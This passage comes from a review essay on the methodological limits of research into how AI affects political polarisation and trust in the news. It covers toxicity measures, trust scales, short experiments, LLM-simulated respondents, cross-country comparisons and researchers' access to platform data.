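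A toxicity score also doesn't show whom a comment attacks. In *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments*, Lee and Kim (2026) collected 1.85 million comments posted after a presidential debate in September 2024 and used an LLM to identify the targets of people who repeatedly wrote toxic comments. Among those who commented only on conservative channels, 27 per cent mainly attacked conservatives. The equivalent figure for liberal channels was 7 per cent. A toxic comment under a conservative video may therefore come from a loyal viewer attacking Democrats or from a visitor attacking the loyal viewers.

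Lee and Kim collected the comments about a month after they were posted, so they saw only those that had not been removed. If a platform starts to delete more abuse, perhaps with the help of AI, the remaining comments will look more civil even if people are writing the same things. Singh and colleagues add that their scoring tool was trained mainly on comments from Wikipedia and news sites and may not recognise the irony and coded language common on X.

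These scores are more useful for comparing how people treat the two sides. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) subtracted the toxicity of Twitter posts that mentioned allies from that of posts that mentioned opponents, much as one subtracts thermometer ratings. Posts that mentioned opponents were more toxic in all nine countries. The subtraction removes general rudeness from the measure, although it still covers only people who post in public. If people used AI to make their comments polite, the raw scores and the difference could both be low even when the commenters despised each other.

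### Trust scales and what people read

Researchers have no standard way to measure trust in the news media. Prochazka and Schweiger (2019), in *How to Measure Generalized Trust in News Media?*, wrote that no valid and accepted measure of general trust existed. They adapted two detailed scales, one for trust in the coverage of a particular topic and one for credibility, and both fitted German survey data well. Seven years later, the review by Liu and colleagues still found that researchers measure trust in very different ways.

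People rate accuracy differently when asked about "the news media" than when asked about the media they use most. In a 2017 survey by the American Press Institute, 8 per cent of Republicans and 31 per cent of Democrats called the news media "very accurate". When asked about the media they used most, 40 per cent of Republicans gave that answer, similar to the figure for Democrats. A study of whether AI widens the political divide over the press could therefore find that it does or that it doesn't, depending on which question it used.

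People who trust the news more do not necessarily read much more of it. Tsfati, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,542 Swedes four times for *Exploring Possible Explanations for the Modest Relationship Between News Media Trust and News Use*. Trust in a particular outlet did not predict news use better than trust in the media generally, contrary to their expectations. The link between trust and use of mainstream news was stronger among people who had little wish to avoid the news.

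*Re-assessing the Dynamics of News Use and Trust*, however, followed a panel of 1,294 people in France during the 2022 election and found that trust in a source led people to use it more. It used a statistical model that separates changes within a person from lasting differences between people. The two results are compatible, since trust can influence what people read and still predict it poorly, because habit, price and convenience matter too.

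The link may also be weak because a single trust scale combines people who behave in opposite ways. *Two Forms of Media Distrust* (2026) describes a study in which 739 Germans answered surveys and let a browser plug-in record the websites they visited around the 2021 federal election. Sceptics, who said they checked reports against other sources, visited more news sites than other people, while cynics, who thought the media systematically lied, visited fewer. A conventional trust scale had weak or undetectable links with most measures of news use.

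This makes it less surprising that subscribers to the Süddeutsche Zeitung reported slightly lower trust after a quiz on AI images but visited the newspaper more. The quiz may have made them more sceptical without making them cynical. Campante and colleagues' trust questions can't distinguish scepticism from cynicism, so their result is weak evidence either that AI is driving readers away from the press or that AI is making them value the press.

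### One article is not an institution

Researchers often ask how believable an article is, then discuss the answer as if it measured trust in the media. Hellmueller and Trilling reviewed 259 quantitative studies of credibility published between 1951 and 2018. Most of these studies distinguished in theory between the credibility of a message, its source and the medium, but their scales did not follow that division. A meta-analysis of AI labels reports results for "source credibility", which may therefore include some judgements of the article.

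A reader's rating of one article is weak evidence of her trust in the newspaper, because she bases that trust on much more than one article. Suppose her trust were the average of her ratings of the last 200 articles she read there. If an AI label made her rate one article half a point lower, her trust would fall by 0.0025 points, far too little for any survey to detect. If the newspaper labelled every article, the fall could eventually reach half a point.

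Readers' trust in a news outlet is not simply the average of their trust in its articles. One invented quotation may do more damage than many accurate reports can repair, and a loyal reader may dismiss a weak article as an exception. Two experiments on AI labels show that belief in individual items and trust in their source can each change with little or no change in the other, so neither measure can substitute for the other. Altay and Gilardi found that labels made headlines less believable but left trust in the news unchanged, while Toff and Simon found that a label lowered trust in the outlet but hardly affected ratings of the article.

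### Comparison groups and short experiments

An experiment measures the difference between two groups, so its result depends on what the comparison group did. For example, Kim and colleagues compared their chatbots with an agreeable one, so their results can't show whether their chatbots reduced hostility or the agreeable one increased it. Adding a group that talked to a chatbot about gardening would separate these possibilities. Adding a group that had no conversation would also show whether talking to any friendly chatbot changes people's answers.

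Most follow-ups are short. Piccardi and colleagues' study on X lasted ten days, and many chatbot researchers measured opinions only minutes after the conversation. Those who checked again after several weeks found that changes in feelings had mostly disappeared. This is good evidence about a single conversation, but people are exposed repeatedly in everyday life, and small effects can build up if new ones arrive before the old ones fade.

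As an invented example, suppose each day's exposure to an agreeable chatbot raises hostility by 0.1 points out of 100, and a tenth of the accumulated effect fades each day. An experiment with one conversation would find an increase of at most 0.1 points, which would almost disappear within a month. Someone who used the chatbot every day would gradually become 1 point more hostile and remain so. But people might instead become bored with the chatbot and stop being influenced by it. Only a long study could tell whether the effect builds up or boredom ends it.

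Many experiments also make people see material they would normally avoid. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, where people could talk about whatever they liked, the covert chatbot had about a tenth of the effect of a single open conversation. Forced-exposure experiments measure the effect of AI on an average volunteer, so they can't show its effect on people who would choose to talk to it about politics. Those people may have firmer opinions or look for a chatbot that expresses the same ones.

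Participants may also guess what the researchers want, especially if a survey asks them to rate Republicans, has them talk to a friendly chatbot playing one, and then asks for the rating again. Some will give a warmer answer to be helpful. Behaviour is harder to fake when it costs money. In Walter's second trial, people who had talked to a chatbot gave opponents no more money than the others did, so their slightly more favourable answers may not have meant much in practice. Waiting longer before the second survey, or having a different researcher ask the questions, would make the purpose less obvious.

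### AI detectors, simulated people and old models

Researchers who study real platforms usually have to guess which posts AI helped to write. Wang and colleagues applied the label "LLM-assisted" to the 30 per cent of Reddit comments that scored lowest for human authorship. If people had used an LLM for 5 per cent of the comments, at least five in six of the labelled ones would have been human-written, even if the detector had ranked every comment perfectly. Comparing labelled with unlabelled comments would then mostly mean comparing two styles of human writing.

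Some researchers replace human participants with LLMs told to answer as a particular kind of person would. In *A Natural Language Agentic Approach to Study Affective Polarization*, Malvicini, Gajewska and colleagues (2026) created 154 such agents, half Democrats and half Republicans. The agents talked in pairs about immigration or the meaning of life and rated both parties on feeling thermometers before and after. The simulated Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose by about 6 points on average, whichever topic they discussed, and the simulated Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose by about 1 point.

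The researchers present this as a demonstration of their software, not a finding about voters. They note that an earlier experiment with people also found greater warmth after conversations between the parties. But the LLM may have learned about that kind of result from its training data, in which case the agreement proves little. Feroz and Kunst ran a more demanding test by comparing their own participants with simulated copies. The simulated conservatives reacted to milder headlines that had barely affected the real ones. Simulations can help researchers choose what to test, but they are not evidence that AI changes polarisation or trust.

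Models also go out of date faster than researchers can publish. Argyle and colleagues tested GPT-3 in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Malvicini and colleagues used Gemini Flash 2.0, which was no longer new when their paper came out in 2026. The error rate of a news assistant or the realism of a fake can change with the next release, whereas readers' dislike of an AI label depends on what they think AI does, which may change more slowly. Because later models have generally become more capable, an older finding that AI was harmless deserves less confidence than an older finding that it was persuasive. Researchers could help by publishing their materials so that others can repeat an experiment with each new model.

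### Changes that reach everyone

An experiment on individuals can't measure a change that affects both the treatment and comparison groups. Suppose people's trust in news video falls from 70 to 60 out of 100 because everyone has heard about deepfakes. If a researcher then warns half of the participants about deepfakes and their trust falls to 58, the experiment correctly measures the warning's effect as 2 points. It doesn't measure the earlier 10-point fall, because that happened in both groups.

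The effect of knowing that video can be faked may already be hard to measure, because researchers can no longer easily find people who don't know it. By November 2022, fewer than a tenth of participants in the research on the liar's dividend had never heard of deepfakes. Small effects in recent experiments on warnings therefore don't show that general awareness has had little effect.

Other changes happen only when many people are affected. A newspaper might lay off reporters because its readers have switched to AI summaries, or politicians might write angrier posts because a new ranking promotes such posts. Giving one volunteer a different feed or assistant would not cause either of these changes.

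To study such changes, researchers have to compare whole societies. *The link between changing news use and trust* (Fletcher, Andı and colleagues, 2025) analysed 667,001 survey answers from 46 countries between 2015 and 2023. Its model separated differences between individuals from changes in a country over time. Individuals who got news from social media trusted the news less. Trust also fell more in countries where people as a whole moved from television news to social media. The researchers suggest that criticism and ridicule of journalists on social media create a climate in which people can challenge everything.

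Such comparisons are weaker evidence of cause than experiments, because many other things change in a country at the same time. Fletcher and colleagues call for more research on the mechanisms. Researchers could apply their method to AI by comparing countries where AI services arrived at different times. In 2025, people in Britain were more than twice as likely as people in France to have seen an AI answer to a search. AI would become a more plausible cause if trust fell after such answers spread in one country but not in similar countries without them, and if this happened again when they spread elsewhere.

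### The studies that are missing

The most important gap is in long-term research on ordinary chatbots. Velez and colleagues' experiment lasted only eight weeks and used a chatbot service they had built themselves. Nobody has randomly assigned people to use or avoid a commercial assistant for a year and measured their opinions, feelings about parties and trust in the news. Without such a study, researchers can't tell whether an assistant that usually agrees with its users slowly hardens their views. The study may be difficult to run, because people in the group without an assistant would still see AI answers in search engines.

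Most of the evidence on polarisation comes from the United States. *The role of (social) media in political polarization* included 81 American samples and six from South Korea, the next most common country. In a country governed by coalitions, a chatbot could make voters dislike one rival party more and another less. Parties that have to govern together may also restrain hostility between their supporters.

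Trust has also changed differently across countries. Fletcher and colleagues found that it had fallen in countries where the media have close ties to political parties, as in much of southern Europe, but had stayed stable in northern European countries with strong public broadcasters. Where the government controls the press, a fall in trust could be a good sign. A chatbot might help people there find independent reporting, or it might repeat official claims because they dominate the local-language web. Surveys are also harder to interpret there, since people may be afraid to say that they distrust state television.

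Reviewers of disinformation research found that most studies that named a language used English. The lack of research in other languages matters because AI does not work equally well in all of them, and errors may be most common in the languages studied least. The chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested made about twice as many errors about the news in Hindi as in the other five languages.

Evidence is also lacking on private messages. A fake that a cousin forwards to a family WhatsApp group may be more convincing than the same fake from an unknown account, because people trust the cousin. It may also go uncorrected, because fact-checkers and journalists do not see it. The count of viral WhatsApp messages in India included little AI-made material, but it did not cover messages that had not gone viral or measure how readers reacted.

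Researchers have also paid little attention to local news. The experiments on AI labels and fakes mostly used national or international stories, invented outlets or well-known publishers. Readers of a small-town newspaper may know its reporter personally, which could make them more forgiving of AI or more upset by it. They may also have no second source to check, so an AI-written site's error about a council planning decision could go unnoticed for months.

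Few researchers have measured trust and polarisation in the same study. The experiment that removed reshared posts from Facebook measured both, as did the work on the liar's dividend. Campante and colleagues, however, have not yet reported whether readers with different politics reacted differently to the quiz on AI images. A study that followed the same people over time could test whether those who lose trust in the news go on to dislike their political opponents more, or whether growing dislike comes first.

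### Access to platform and chatbot data

Many of these gaps persist because companies hold the data. Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and replaced it with a library that researchers must apply to use. Singh and colleagues used a collection that others had assembled by searching for political keywords. It left out any reply without a keyword, so many arguments were incomplete.

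Chatbot conversations are even harder to obtain. They are private and cover health and relationships as well as politics, so companies have good reasons not to share them. Companies also have a commercial interest in deciding which questions outsiders can ask. Meta gave academics exceptional access when it collaborated with them on research into the 2020 election, but the project's outside observer said the company had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence.

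The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to some of this material. It covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Approved researchers can request non-public data if they need it to study systemic risks, which include harm to elections and public debate. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Companies can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The risks must also concern the EU, so the law does little for someone studying an election in Brazil. It is less clear how far the law covers chatbot conversations that involve no search.

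Researchers can also ask users for their data. EU law lets people obtain copies of their personal data, and ChatGPT users can download their conversations and share them. The plug-in used in Germany recorded the content of web pages, with people's consent, for a median of 61 days, and similar software could record both AI answers and the news articles people read. People who agree to this may be unusually trusting, and browser plug-ins miss what happens in phone apps. But combined with repeated surveys, these records would let researchers compare an assistant's answers about politics with later changes in users' feelings and trust.
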